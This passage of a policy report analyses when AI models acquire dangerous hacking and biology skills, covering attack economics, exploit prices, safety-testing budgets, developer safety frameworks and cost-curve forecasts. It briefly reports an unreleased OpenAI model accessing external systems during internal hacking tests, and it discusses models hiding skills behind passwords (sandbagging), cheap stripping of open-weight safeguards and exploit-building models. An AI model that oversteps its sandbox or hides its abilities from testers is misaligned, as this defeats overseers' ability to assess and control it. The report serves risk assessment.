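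Florêncio and Herley asked in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) why most internet users come to no harm although almost all of them are careless. Their answer is that an attack has to pay on average. An attacker who works through a large population needs

chance of success × average gain > cost per target

where the average gain covers only the victims from whom he actually gets money. It doesn't help him that some targets are very profitable unless he can find them cheaply.

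Suppose a skilled attacker spends $500 worth of his time on each company he tries, and one company in a hundred yields $20,000. He brings in an average of $200 per attempt, a net loss of $300, so he doesn't bother, even though he could break into the companies that would yield money. If a model does the same work for $50, he makes $150 per attempt. Attacks that nobody carried out for twenty years then become routine, although the skill and the victims haven't changed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network cost about $50 in computing, so a cost reduction of this size is plausible for some attacks.

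But breaking in is only part of the cost per target. The criminal also has to turn access into money, find accounts to receive it and avoid the police, and Hughes and colleagues regard this tedious work as a main obstacle to growth. If hacking becomes free but the other work still costs $250 per attempt, the attack in the example remains unprofitable. The gain can also fall as more criminals join in. Forum members who made money from automated websites and romance fraud already complain that AI has crowded their markets and made victims suspicious.

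In 2012, Herley used similar reasoning to explain why email swindlers so often say they are from Nigeria. An absurd story puts off everyone except the most credulous, which the swindler needs because each reply takes him hours of conversation. A chatbot that conducts the conversation for a few cents removes much of this work, so swindlers could approach sceptical people with a believable story instead. They would need a low price and a model that doesn't refuse, but no new skill, since ordinary chat models already out-argue professional persuaders.

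Criminals can therefore be eager to use a skill but have almost no interest in paying to develop it. They attack more when attacking is cheaper, and the price depends on what lawful customers have paid developers to build.

### State contracts and an open prize

Governments have far more money and can buy in secret, so published contracts give only a lower limit on their spending. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) reports that Twenty, founded by former military hackers, signed American contracts worth up to $12.6 million to speed up and automate attacks on computer networks with AI. By June 2026 investors valued it at $1 billion and had put in another $100 million. Its chief executive, Joseph Lin, says in Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026) that the company exists to "industrialize cyber warfare".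 The valuation is perhaps more informative than the contracts, because investors are betting that governments will buy many times more than they have so far.

US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks, received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), it is using the money to test commercial models for attack and defence and to build systems that let operators switch between models, including foreign ones. A buyer who expects to switch pays to use whatever skill the market provides and has little reason to finance one model's training, since a better general model may overtake that model in months, as Astra overtook GPT-5.6-Cyber.

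Some states buy the result and leave the method to a contractor. According to documents leaked from i-Soon in 2024, the Chinese company, which hacked for the police and other agencies, priced data from Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000. A contractor paid for results will use AI if it costs less than its staff. Better models might then increase its profit or let it afford to attack more ministries, without changing what the state spends.

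In 2023 DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, which offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. In the semi-final in August 2024, the entries found 37 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted. In the final a year later, they found 54, more than three quarters of those planted, and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winner, Team Atlanta, received $4 million.

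DARPA's prize mostly paid for what this report calls elicitation, because most of the work went into the software around the models. The teams combined commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with older methods such as fuzzing, in which a program feeds software random input until something breaks. The prize is therefore weaker evidence that demand produces a skill on schedule than it first appears. Between the semi-final and the final, the commercial models also improved a good deal for reasons unconnected with the prize, and the organisers changed the tasks. Running the 2025 systems with the 2024 models would show how much of the gain came from the teams' own work.

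DARPA rewarded fixing vulnerabilities more than finding them, and required the finalists to publish their code. That gave a free system to defenders who could never have paid for one, but also to attackers, who can leave out the part that writes patches.

### What an unknown flaw sells for

Brokers buy and resell, mostly to governments, working exploits for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2 million for a way to break into an iPhone without any action by its owner. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for attacks on phones. In 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million for exploits against iPhones.

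Sellers get less than the advertised maximums. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, admitted selling eight secret hacking components to a Russian broker. The broker had promised him millions more but paid him about $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per component.

The rise from $2 million to $7 million doesn't by itself show that demand grew, because phones also became much harder to break into in those years. The resulting scarcity would raise the price even if governments wanted no more exploits than before. Similarly, if AI made exploits plentiful, prices would fall and sales would rise, and anyone who looked only at the price would wrongly conclude that demand had fallen.

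Google counted 75 zero-day flaws that attackers used in 2024. Assuming an average price of $1 million, they were worth $75 million in total. This estimate is very rough because many attackers find their own flaws, and a broker may sell the same one to several governments. Lawful buyers spend on a similar scale. Microsoft paid outside researchers $17 million for reporting flaws in the year to June 2025, and Google paid nearly $12 million in 2024.

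The yearly demand for newly found flaws seems to be around $100 million, two to four times the estimated cost of training a strong existing model on ten thousand hacking tasks. On these figures, hacking is a skill worth paying for in its own right, which gives some support to demand gating. OpenAI's sale of GPT-6 Cyber to approved defenders suggests that at least one developer agrees. But the margin is thin after allowing for falling prices and the buyers a lawful company must turn away. Developers also earn billions of dollars from programmers, far more than the whole trade in flaws is worth. If training for ordinary coding supplies even half of the skill, the trade in flaws has very little effect on when models acquire it.

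### The few who want biological weapons

Markets provide almost no evidence about biological terrorism, because there are hardly any customers. In 2022, Derrick Tin and colleagues searched a global database of terrorist attacks and found 33 that involved biological agents between 1970 and 2019, out of more than 200,000 attacks in total. The 33 attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Of the injured, 751 fell ill in 1984, when followers of an Indian guru contaminated salad bars in Oregon to try to swing a local election. Five of the dead were victims of the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to a scientist at an American army laboratory.

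Researchers have offered several reasons for the small numbers. Brian Jenkins, who studied terrorism at the RAND Corporation, argued in the 1970s that terrorists generally want attention more than mass deaths. Guns and bombs are familiar and reliable, and a contagious disease would also reach the attacker's own people. Groups that did want mass death, such as Aum Shinrikyo, mostly failed because they lacked organisation and skill. It is hard to tell how much of the rarity comes from lack of interest and how much from lack of ability, because people seldom seriously attempt what they believe is impossible. Florêncio and Herley's rule helps little here because these attackers aren't seeking profit.

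Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, doubts that lack of interest will protect people for long. He warned in 2022 that thousands of people could soon be able to assemble a pandemic virus if someone published a suitable blueprint. In a group that large, even a very small proportion of murderous people would be enough to start a pandemic.

The arithmetic differs from that of a mass market. Expected harm is

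number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from one success

Many people try to make harmful deepfakes, each is likely to succeed, and each success harms one victim, so a safeguard that stops 90 per cent of users prevents about 90 per cent of the harm. Suppose instead that two groups a year try to start a pandemic, each has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, and a success would kill a million people. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. If a model raises each group's chance to one in a hundred, the expected toll rises to 20,000 deaths a year, even though nobody has sold anything and no new product has been discussed on forums.

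No developer would train a model for two such customers, and a criminal reseller could not make a living from them. If only people who wanted the weapon paid for the skill, it would never appear. The demand that leads developers to build it comes from drug companies, hospitals and universities, which want models that can design proteins and correct a failing experiment. They will pay for these skills whether or not anyone misuses them.

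## What each view implies for capability evaluations

A developer that trains models for drug companies or programmers has to judge, largely by testing, whether each new model is also dangerous. When a model fails a test of exploit writing, for example, the testers know only that they could not get the skill from this model with the prompts, tools, computing time and any further training they used. The usual summary, that the model is "not capable" of the task, is a stronger claim.

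*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which examines ways to delete skills from models with public weights, makes the attacker's budget part of the definition of safety. In simplified form, a model is safe if

highest score after any attack that costs at most *B* ≤ τ

where τ is the highest acceptable score on the dangerous task. The same model can meet this condition at *B* = $10,000 and break it at $1 million, so "not capable" is an incomplete claim until the testers name *B*. They also can't try every possible attack, so their best result is only a lower bound on the score in the formula.

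If demand decides when skills appear, a finding that a model is "not capable" holds only until someone spends more on the skill than the testers did. Anyone could do this with an open-weight model.

If difficulty decides when dangerous capabilities appear, an evaluation's finding that a model lacks one holds until the next base model or a new training method arrives. A new training method also works on old open-weight models, including ones that passed their safety tests years earlier.

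If dangerous skills are by-products of useful ones, a developer needs to test for them each time it improves a related useful skill. A developer that improves its coding model in March and again in May needs to test it for hacking both times, even if the base model is the same and neither update involved security. An ordinary product update has already made GPT-4o much more persuasive.

### How much testers can miss

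In 2023, many safety tests examined models more or less as they came out of training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collected published results on ways to improve a finished model with little extra compute. It expressed each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. One example was Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 per cent as much compute as Toolformer's original training.

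Most of the improvements helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training run. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 1 per cent would be $500,000. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by applying protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

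These gains were often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions improved its instruction-following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but didn't improve its performance on many other language tests. Several techniques also worked only on models that were large enough, as difficulty gating would predict.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies skills that a model has but doesn't show. The paper defines a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. For example, a prompt that contains a French dictionary would not be a reasonable test of whether a model can translate French words. Since nobody can try every prompt, it is hard to show that a model lacks a skill.

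Like *The Elicitation Game*, their study used models trained to hide a skill behind a password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good worked example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the examples were often wrong or hard for the model to imitate, performance stayed lower no matter how many were used.

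If a model surpasses human experts at a skill, good examples of that skill may not exist. Reinforcement learning only requires someone to recognise a good answer, and it often still worked, provided the model's first attempts were good enough to learn from.

Experiments like this let testers estimate how much a failed test should reassure them. Suppose they think there is a probability *p* that the model has the skill, and their methods would find it with probability *q* if it did. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the skill is

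*p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*)

If the probability *p* that a model has a skill is 30 per cent before testing, failing to find the skill lowers it to 4 per cent when the method finds nine such skills in ten, but only to 18 per cent when it finds half. Researchers can use password-locked models to measure *q*, the share of skills a method finds, but the result is probably too high, because the locked skill is complete and only needs switching on, while an ordinary model may have parts of a skill that no training has yet combined.

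Testers' methods also improve. *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning because activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, had failed to bring out hidden skills. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a form of steering that matches fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models without changing their weights. But an edit that recovered a skill hidden by training did not recover one hidden by a prompt. A tester who doesn't know why a model is underperforming may therefore need to try several methods.

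Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied an ordinary open-weight model with no deliberately hidden skill. Using eight hours on one high-end processor, they raised its success rate on hacking puzzles for high school students by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting rate. That much processor time costs at most $40, at $4 to $5 an hour. They also reviewed published safety tests of OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The testers had given each model several attempts at a task, but no tester had let a model train on its own successes.

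Other models may have less room for cheap improvement. OpenAI spent far more on gpt-oss and hardly raised its hacking scores. Testers have to measure the elicitation gap for each model, because a correction based on another model's gap could be badly wrong.

### Tests that stop too soon

Testers can also miss a skill because they usually limit the number of tokens a model may use on a task, and the limit may be too low. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

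The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 20 points would take about 13 times as many tokens. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, so a run at the higher limit would cost roughly $130. A criminal with one valuable target could easily afford that, but the expense would add up for a tester who has to repeat hundreds of tasks.

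A low token limit mainly cuts off long tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. No model that AISI tested completed its simulated corporate attack, *The Last Ones*, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, estimated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

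The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60 per cent faster, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. Forecasters who rely on tests with a low token limit will therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how quickly they are improving.

AISI argues that testers should report capability as a curve against the amount of computing used. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. Extra computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, so hacking tests probably need the highest computing limits.

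Limits can also distort comparisons between open-weight and private models. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares 26 models on a cybersecurity benchmark without its usual limit on messages. The two best open-weight models matched or beat the two strongest private models tested, and one of them cost less than a tenth as much to run. A regulator who saw only the scores under the usual limit might think open-weight models were further behind.

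### How hard the rules tell testers to try

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most specific rule about targeted training. Tests should approximate everything the assumed attacker could get from the model. Testers use the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses, and they should fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) applies this rule to an actual release. For a model whose weights stay private, the framework calls for targeted training only if the assumed attacker could do it.

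OpenAI also treats releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it as a reason for a new assessment. This fits the demand view, because both changes let other people spend money on developing the skill. But under a footnote, if OpenAI fine-tunes a model that was below its High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safeguards unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. This fits the demand view badly, because on that view fine-tuning is the most likely way for a dangerous skill to appear, so the developer should test for it by default.

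The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy called for using 1 per cent of a model's training computing on elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety margin. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, 1 per cent would have been enough for most of the improvements known at the time, but many of those improvements each raised performance by more than a sixfold increase in training computing would have. In 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with a requirement to match the expected efforts of attackers, on the grounds that specific methods go out of date.

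Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, but it sets no minimum and does not require targeted training. For new biological and chemical weapons, it describes one attacker in unusual detail, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Anthropic could easily turn that description into a testing budget, but the policy doesn't require testers to spend what such a team would.

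Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is organised around capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to detect models approaching these levels, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches them. In the framework's first version, from 2024, the company aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. That schedule covered both better base models and better training of existing ones. In a version from early 2025, the company promised to give models suitable supporting software during tests but did not set a training budget.

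The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, this chapter of the code concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. It calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what realistic misusers could do, with fine-tuning as one possible technique. A framework document by METR (2025) that draws on the code adds fixed points during development for light and full tests, along with safety margins. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk, so developers of open-source models that do pose such risk must assess them too. Because any misuser can fine-tune an open-weight model, matching realistic misusers should in practice mean targeted training.

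| Rule | How hard testers must try | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As hard as the assumed attacker | Expected before a release of weights |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1% of training computing | Covered by that budget |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "Significant effort" | No explicit rule |
| Google DeepMind, early 2025 | With suitable supporting software | No set budget |
| EU code | State of the art, matching realistic misusers | One of several suggested techniques |

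Apart from Anthropic's abandoned 1 per cent figure, none of these rules sets an amount of money or computing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises another company's framework for the same omission. The reviewers gave that framework 75 per cent for matching attackers' efforts, but noted that it did not specify what resources attackers have or how much computing goes into fine-tuning.

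OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Yet its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on its legal duties, also describes some tests as helping to rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level. A lower bound alone can't rule that out. If testers get a score of 20 and the danger level is 50, they still need a reason to think nobody else could get 50.

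### Reporting what the skill would cost

Testers could supply that reason by reporting how the score rises with spending. Similar curves already exist for the cost of running a model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots the share of hacking challenges a model solves within each dollar limit. For training, testers could report a model's skill after an additional $10,000, $1 million and $100 million is spent on training, with a fixed amount of computing for each test run.

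The figures below are invented. They show the percentage of simulated network attacks that a model completes, and the danger level is 50 per cent.

| Additional targeted training | Model A | Model B | Model B after a coding upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 46% |
| $10,000 | 9% | 4% | 49% |
| $1 million | 61% | 6% | 58% |
| $100 million | 80% | 11% | 70% |

A and B get the same result in a pass-or-fail test without additional training, but the curve shows that A is much closer to being dangerous. If A's score rises linearly with the logarithm of spending between $10,000 and $1 million, it reaches 50 per cent at about $380,000. This figure expresses the skill's difficulty as a price, which a regulator can compare with what various attackers could afford.

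Model A behaves as demand gating predicts, and Model B as difficulty gating predicts. The finding that B is safe would still hold after a very large increase in spending on hacking training, but not after the coding upgrade. The upgrade alone raises B's score to 46 per cent, and about $17,000 of targeted training is then enough to make it unsafe. Real models will probably show a mixture of these patterns.

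The price has to include data and training environments, which can cost far more than computing, as they did in the attempt to restore biology knowledge to filtered models. The curve also has to be dated, because better methods and cheaper computing will lower the price even if the model stays the same.

A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one. Suppose a model completes an attack once in 10 million attempts, and each attempt costs 5 cents. A budget of $10,000 buys 200,000 attempts, which will almost certainly all fail, so the model learns nothing. A budget of $1 million buys about two successes, and $100 million buys about 200. The curve could stay flat through the first test and then rise steeply. Giving credit for partial progress, as Anthropic did when it graded crashes by severity, would help testers notice that a model was close to succeeding.

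### The cost of testing

Testing one skill at budgets of $10,000 and $1 million costs slightly over $1 million. Testing four skills costs about $4 million per model, or 0.02 per cent of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. A leading developer can afford this, but most universities and public institutes can't. Hardly anyone would pay for the $100 million test, so its result would have to be estimated.

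Testers can save money by repeating each test only when its last result may be out of date. They could repeat the test that involves no additional training after every upgrade, since by-products would show up in it, and run the $1 million test once for each base model or major new training method. They can also stop a test as soon as the model crosses the danger level. AISI is developing ways to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs, but the flat curve example shows how such predictions could fail.

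The approach suits hacking much better than biology. Laboratory experiments are too slow and expensive for testers to grade many attempts, so they will have to rely on written questions. They could then draw a precise curve for scores on those questions without learning how much it would cost to make a model useful in a laboratory.

### The danger of creating the skill

A tester who trains a model to hack creates the dangerous model that the test is meant to warn about. Someone could steal the model, or it could cause harm during the test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal hacking tests.

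OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that internal testing becomes riskier as models improve. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it now requires its strictest isolation for work with Astra and with models specialised in hacking. The extra monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors. Training a model specifically for a test would need the same precautions, which would add to its cost.

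Whether testers should risk training a dangerous skill into a model depends on who will be able to train the model later. If a developer is about to publish the weights, anyone with the money will soon be able to do the same training, and the developer can't take the model back. Training a copy first, in isolation, adds little danger by comparison. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and kept the retrained versions private. If the weights will stay private and customers can't fine-tune the model, training it for a test may create a skill that nobody else could have added, so testers have a good reason to use only strong prompts, tools and ample computing power.

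A developer can also act on suspicion. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, and it tightened its precautions without waiting for proof. This is safer than training a model until the skill is beyond doubt. But a developer that holds the strong demand view can hardly rule out any skill in any good model, so it would need at least a rough cost curve to decide which models to restrict.

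### Tests as training material

A program that grades a test of a dangerous capability can also grade a model's attempts during training, so the test can be used to teach the capability. Millidge guesses in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* that Anthropic trained on the hacking tests from its safety audits. The general risk exists even if he is wrong, because the more realistic and reliable a test is, the more useful it is for training.

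Some businesses openly combine the two uses. The security company Bugcrowd published results for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and advertises that it "builds the curriculum to climb" the benchmark's levels of skill. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) recommends hacking tasks that get harder and teach specific skills. ExploitBench is well suited to this because, as Anthropic explains, software scores it without a human or AI judge. Millidge also worries that hacking will become a standard benchmark on which developers compete, in which case they would be trying to score highly on a test designed as a warning.

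Test suites contain too few tasks to save a developer much money directly. At the usual price per task, 300 tasks are worth at most $600,000, a small fraction of the estimated cost of serious training for hacking. However, Millidge is mostly concerned with the software around the tasks and the staff's experience of building it, both of which a developer can reuse for as many new tasks as it can afford.

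Separating testers from trainers would help keep tests out of training. An outside institute can run its tasks on a copy of the model without giving the developer the tasks or the grader. Developers that test their own models could forbid their training teams to use the tests, and outside auditors could compare the training environments with the test suite. Unless developers want the model to have the tested skill, they also have a selfish reason to cooperate, because training on a test makes the score useless for judging risk.

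Keeping the tasks secret would not stop rivals from learning from the result. Millidge thinks the most dangerous information about Mythos Preview is that training on cyberattacks works, which he believes rivals could infer from the announcement alone. Publishing a cost curve would also reveal how much the capability costs. Testers could show the full curve to regulators and tell the public only whether the cost is above or below some broad limit, such as $1 million.

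The size of this risk depends on which view is correct. If difficulty decides, a competitor who copies the tests will mostly see its model fail them. If hacking is a by-product of coding, the competitor's model will gain much of the skill without the tests. Copying them helps most when a model could learn the skill but no one has chosen to train it. An ordinary finding of "not capable" is also least reliable for such skills, so a rule against testing them with targeted training would leave regulators with the weakest evidence on the skills where they most need it.

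## What each view implies for forecasts of misuse

A developer can use a safety test to learn about one model, but banks, hospitals and governments need to know when people who mean harm will have a given skill. Forecasters mostly estimate this by extending past trends, and few say whether they think demand or difficulty produced those trends.

### How forecasters set dates now

Many forecasts of hacking use a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Lyptus Research, a safety research group, found in 2026 that the horizon for offensive hacking had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models of early 2026 had a horizon of about three hours. AISI, which requires an 80 per cent success rate, shortened its estimate of the doubling time from about eight months in November 2025 to under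 five in February 2026.

A three-hour horizon must double about 3.7 times to reach a 40-hour working week, which would take 37 months at the slower Lyptus rate and 21 at the faster one. The starting point matters just as much. In July, AISI put the horizon at 14 hours with a large token budget, and reaching 40 hours from there would take about nine months at the faster rate.

Anyone who extends a trend line also assumes that developers will keep spending as they have. If developers began paying for models to practice hacking around 2024, the faster rate of progress since then partly reflects that spending. Progress could slow if they lost interest, or speed up if a government offered a large contract. Someone who thinks hacking ability is a by-product of coding skill would do better to extrapolate coding scores.

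Forecasters who worry about criminals usually also account for the delay before open-weight models match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives this delay as four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, it matched only a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

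AISI warns that the delay does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. The delay is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it, so a jump by the best closed models hardly changes it at first. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Mythos Preview, but its delay on short tasks was still four months because it matched a model from February. If open models had stayed at the level of that February model until December, the delay would have grown to ten months.

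There is no comparable trend in biological attacks, so forecasters ask experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist's estimate was 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if a language model could match a team of leading virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the specialists expected models to reach that level after 2030, but according to the institute, OpenAI's o3 had apparently done so by April 2025.

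The specialists were wrong by at least five years about when the skill would appear, but their estimate of how the skill would change the risk may still be right. They answered the two questions separately, so the error in the date did not affect the risk estimate.

### When a buyer can afford the skill

If payment is the trigger, a forecaster needs a budget and a price. Let C and V again stand for the skill's cost, here at today's prices, and what a buyer would pay, and let g be the rate at which the cost falls. After t years the cost is C × e^(−gt), so the buyer enters when

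C × e^(−gt) = V, and therefore t = ln(C/V) / g

Suppose training a model to break into company networks costs $54 million and the cost falls threefold each year (g = ln 3 ≈ 1.1). A buyer with $2 million needs the cost to fall 27-fold, which takes three years. A buyer with $20 million needs it to fall 2.7-fold, which takes about 0.9 years, so having ten times the money brings the date forward by about 2.1 years.

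| Yearly fall in cost | Wait with $2m | Wait with $20m | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8.1 years | 2.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | 3.0 years | 0.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 0.4 years | 1.0 year |

Whatever a skill costs today, a tenfold difference in budget changes the date it becomes affordable by ln 10 / g, where g is the exponential rate at which costs fall. The faster costs fall, the less demand moves the date. If AI is getting cheaper very quickly, budgets therefore explain little about when skills arrive over a few years, though they can still matter a great deal over a few months.

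If the budget V also grows, at a rate v, the wait shortens to ln(C/V) / (g + v). For example, a $2 million budget that grows by 50% a year is enough to buy the skill after 2.2 years instead of three.

The formula gives the earliest date at which a buyer could pay, and a patient one may hold off. Say the skill would earn him $2 million a year indefinitely, which at a discount rate of 10 per cent is worth $20 million today. He could enter after 0.9 years. But the price is still falling by two thirds a year, so waiting saves him more than the skill would have earned. He does best to wait until

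(g + r) × current cost = yearly earnings

where r is the discount rate. That happens when the cost reaches about $1.7 million, after 3.2 years. Competition shortens the wait, since a buyer who expects a rival to sell the same exploits first will not hold out for a better price.

All of this assumes that the cost C is finite. If no known method works, every buyer has to wait until somebody finds one, and the cost then drops all at once instead of at a steady rate. On the difficulty view, many skills still have no known method that works.

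### How fast training costs fall

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports how quickly the cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic matched its performance for a tenth of the cost, a fall of 3.2-fold a year.

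They also split the fall into two causes. The computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for the image test every nine months. Together, these cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year. The three figures agree closely, but two of them concern the same image test, and none measures the cost of adding one skill to a finished language model.

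Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is much faster than the rate in the formula, but it applies to the cost of using models, not training them. A forecaster who mistakenly used it in the formula would expect the $2 million buyer after 1.3 years instead of three.

Some training costs may hardly fall. In line with the earlier estimates, ten thousand hacking tasks might cost $10 million, and the computing to train on them $24 million. If only computing gets cheaper, with its price falling 3.6-fold a year, the total drops from $34 million to about $12 million in two years and then stays above $10 million. The buyer with $2 million could never afford the training unless models learn to write the tasks or somebody publishes a good set.

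Pilz and colleagues point out that cheaper computing lets more people afford a given level of performance, and gives those who could already afford it more for their money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce it the "critical period". They make an exception for specialised biological models, which may never have needed a large budget. Restoring the protein models' knowledge of viruses, for example, cost under $100.

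### The richest buyer, or the most generous developer

Most skills have many possible buyers, and a skill appears once one of them is able and willing to pay for it. The numbers below are invented, with the same $54 million cost falling threefold each year.

| Buyer | How many | Budget of each | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1,000 | $50,000 | 6.4 years |
| Hacking contractors | 20 | $2m | 3.0 years |
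| Intelligence agency | 1 | $20m | 0.9 years |

The skill appears after 0.9 years. Doubling the number of criminal groups does not change this date, but removing the agency delays it by more than two years. The forecast therefore depends on the agency, the buyer outsiders know least about. If its budget could be anywhere from $5 million to $50 million, the skill could appear in anywhere from a few weeks to 2.2 years.

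The criminals' demand would matter far more if they could pool their money. Together they have $50 million, enough to pay for the training in about a month. Lawful companies pool their customers' money by selling subscriptions. Criminal sellers have not managed to do this, partly because their customers can't tell a good model from a bad one.

An agency would presumably keep its model to itself, so the date when the skill first exists may be a poor guide to when criminals get it. If a developer publishes the weights of a model with the skill, criminals can get it immediately. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, at about $1,200, which every buyer in the table could afford today. When criminals get the skill therefore depends less on their budgets than on when a developer decides to publish a capable model's weights.

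### A prediction about open models

In April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Millidge thought existing open-weight base models could reach similar hacking skill with similar reinforcement learning, and predicted that this would probably happen within a year. Anthropic's own forecast, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), was that models of this level would be widely available in six to twelve months, according to a Chinese summary of their post from May.

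Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, less than five months after Mythos Preview. In September the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can.

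Vonk gives Anthropic's figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That gap of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than the gap of about 2.3 that chance alone would typically produce between two equally good models. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. One researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour on the work themselves. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer.

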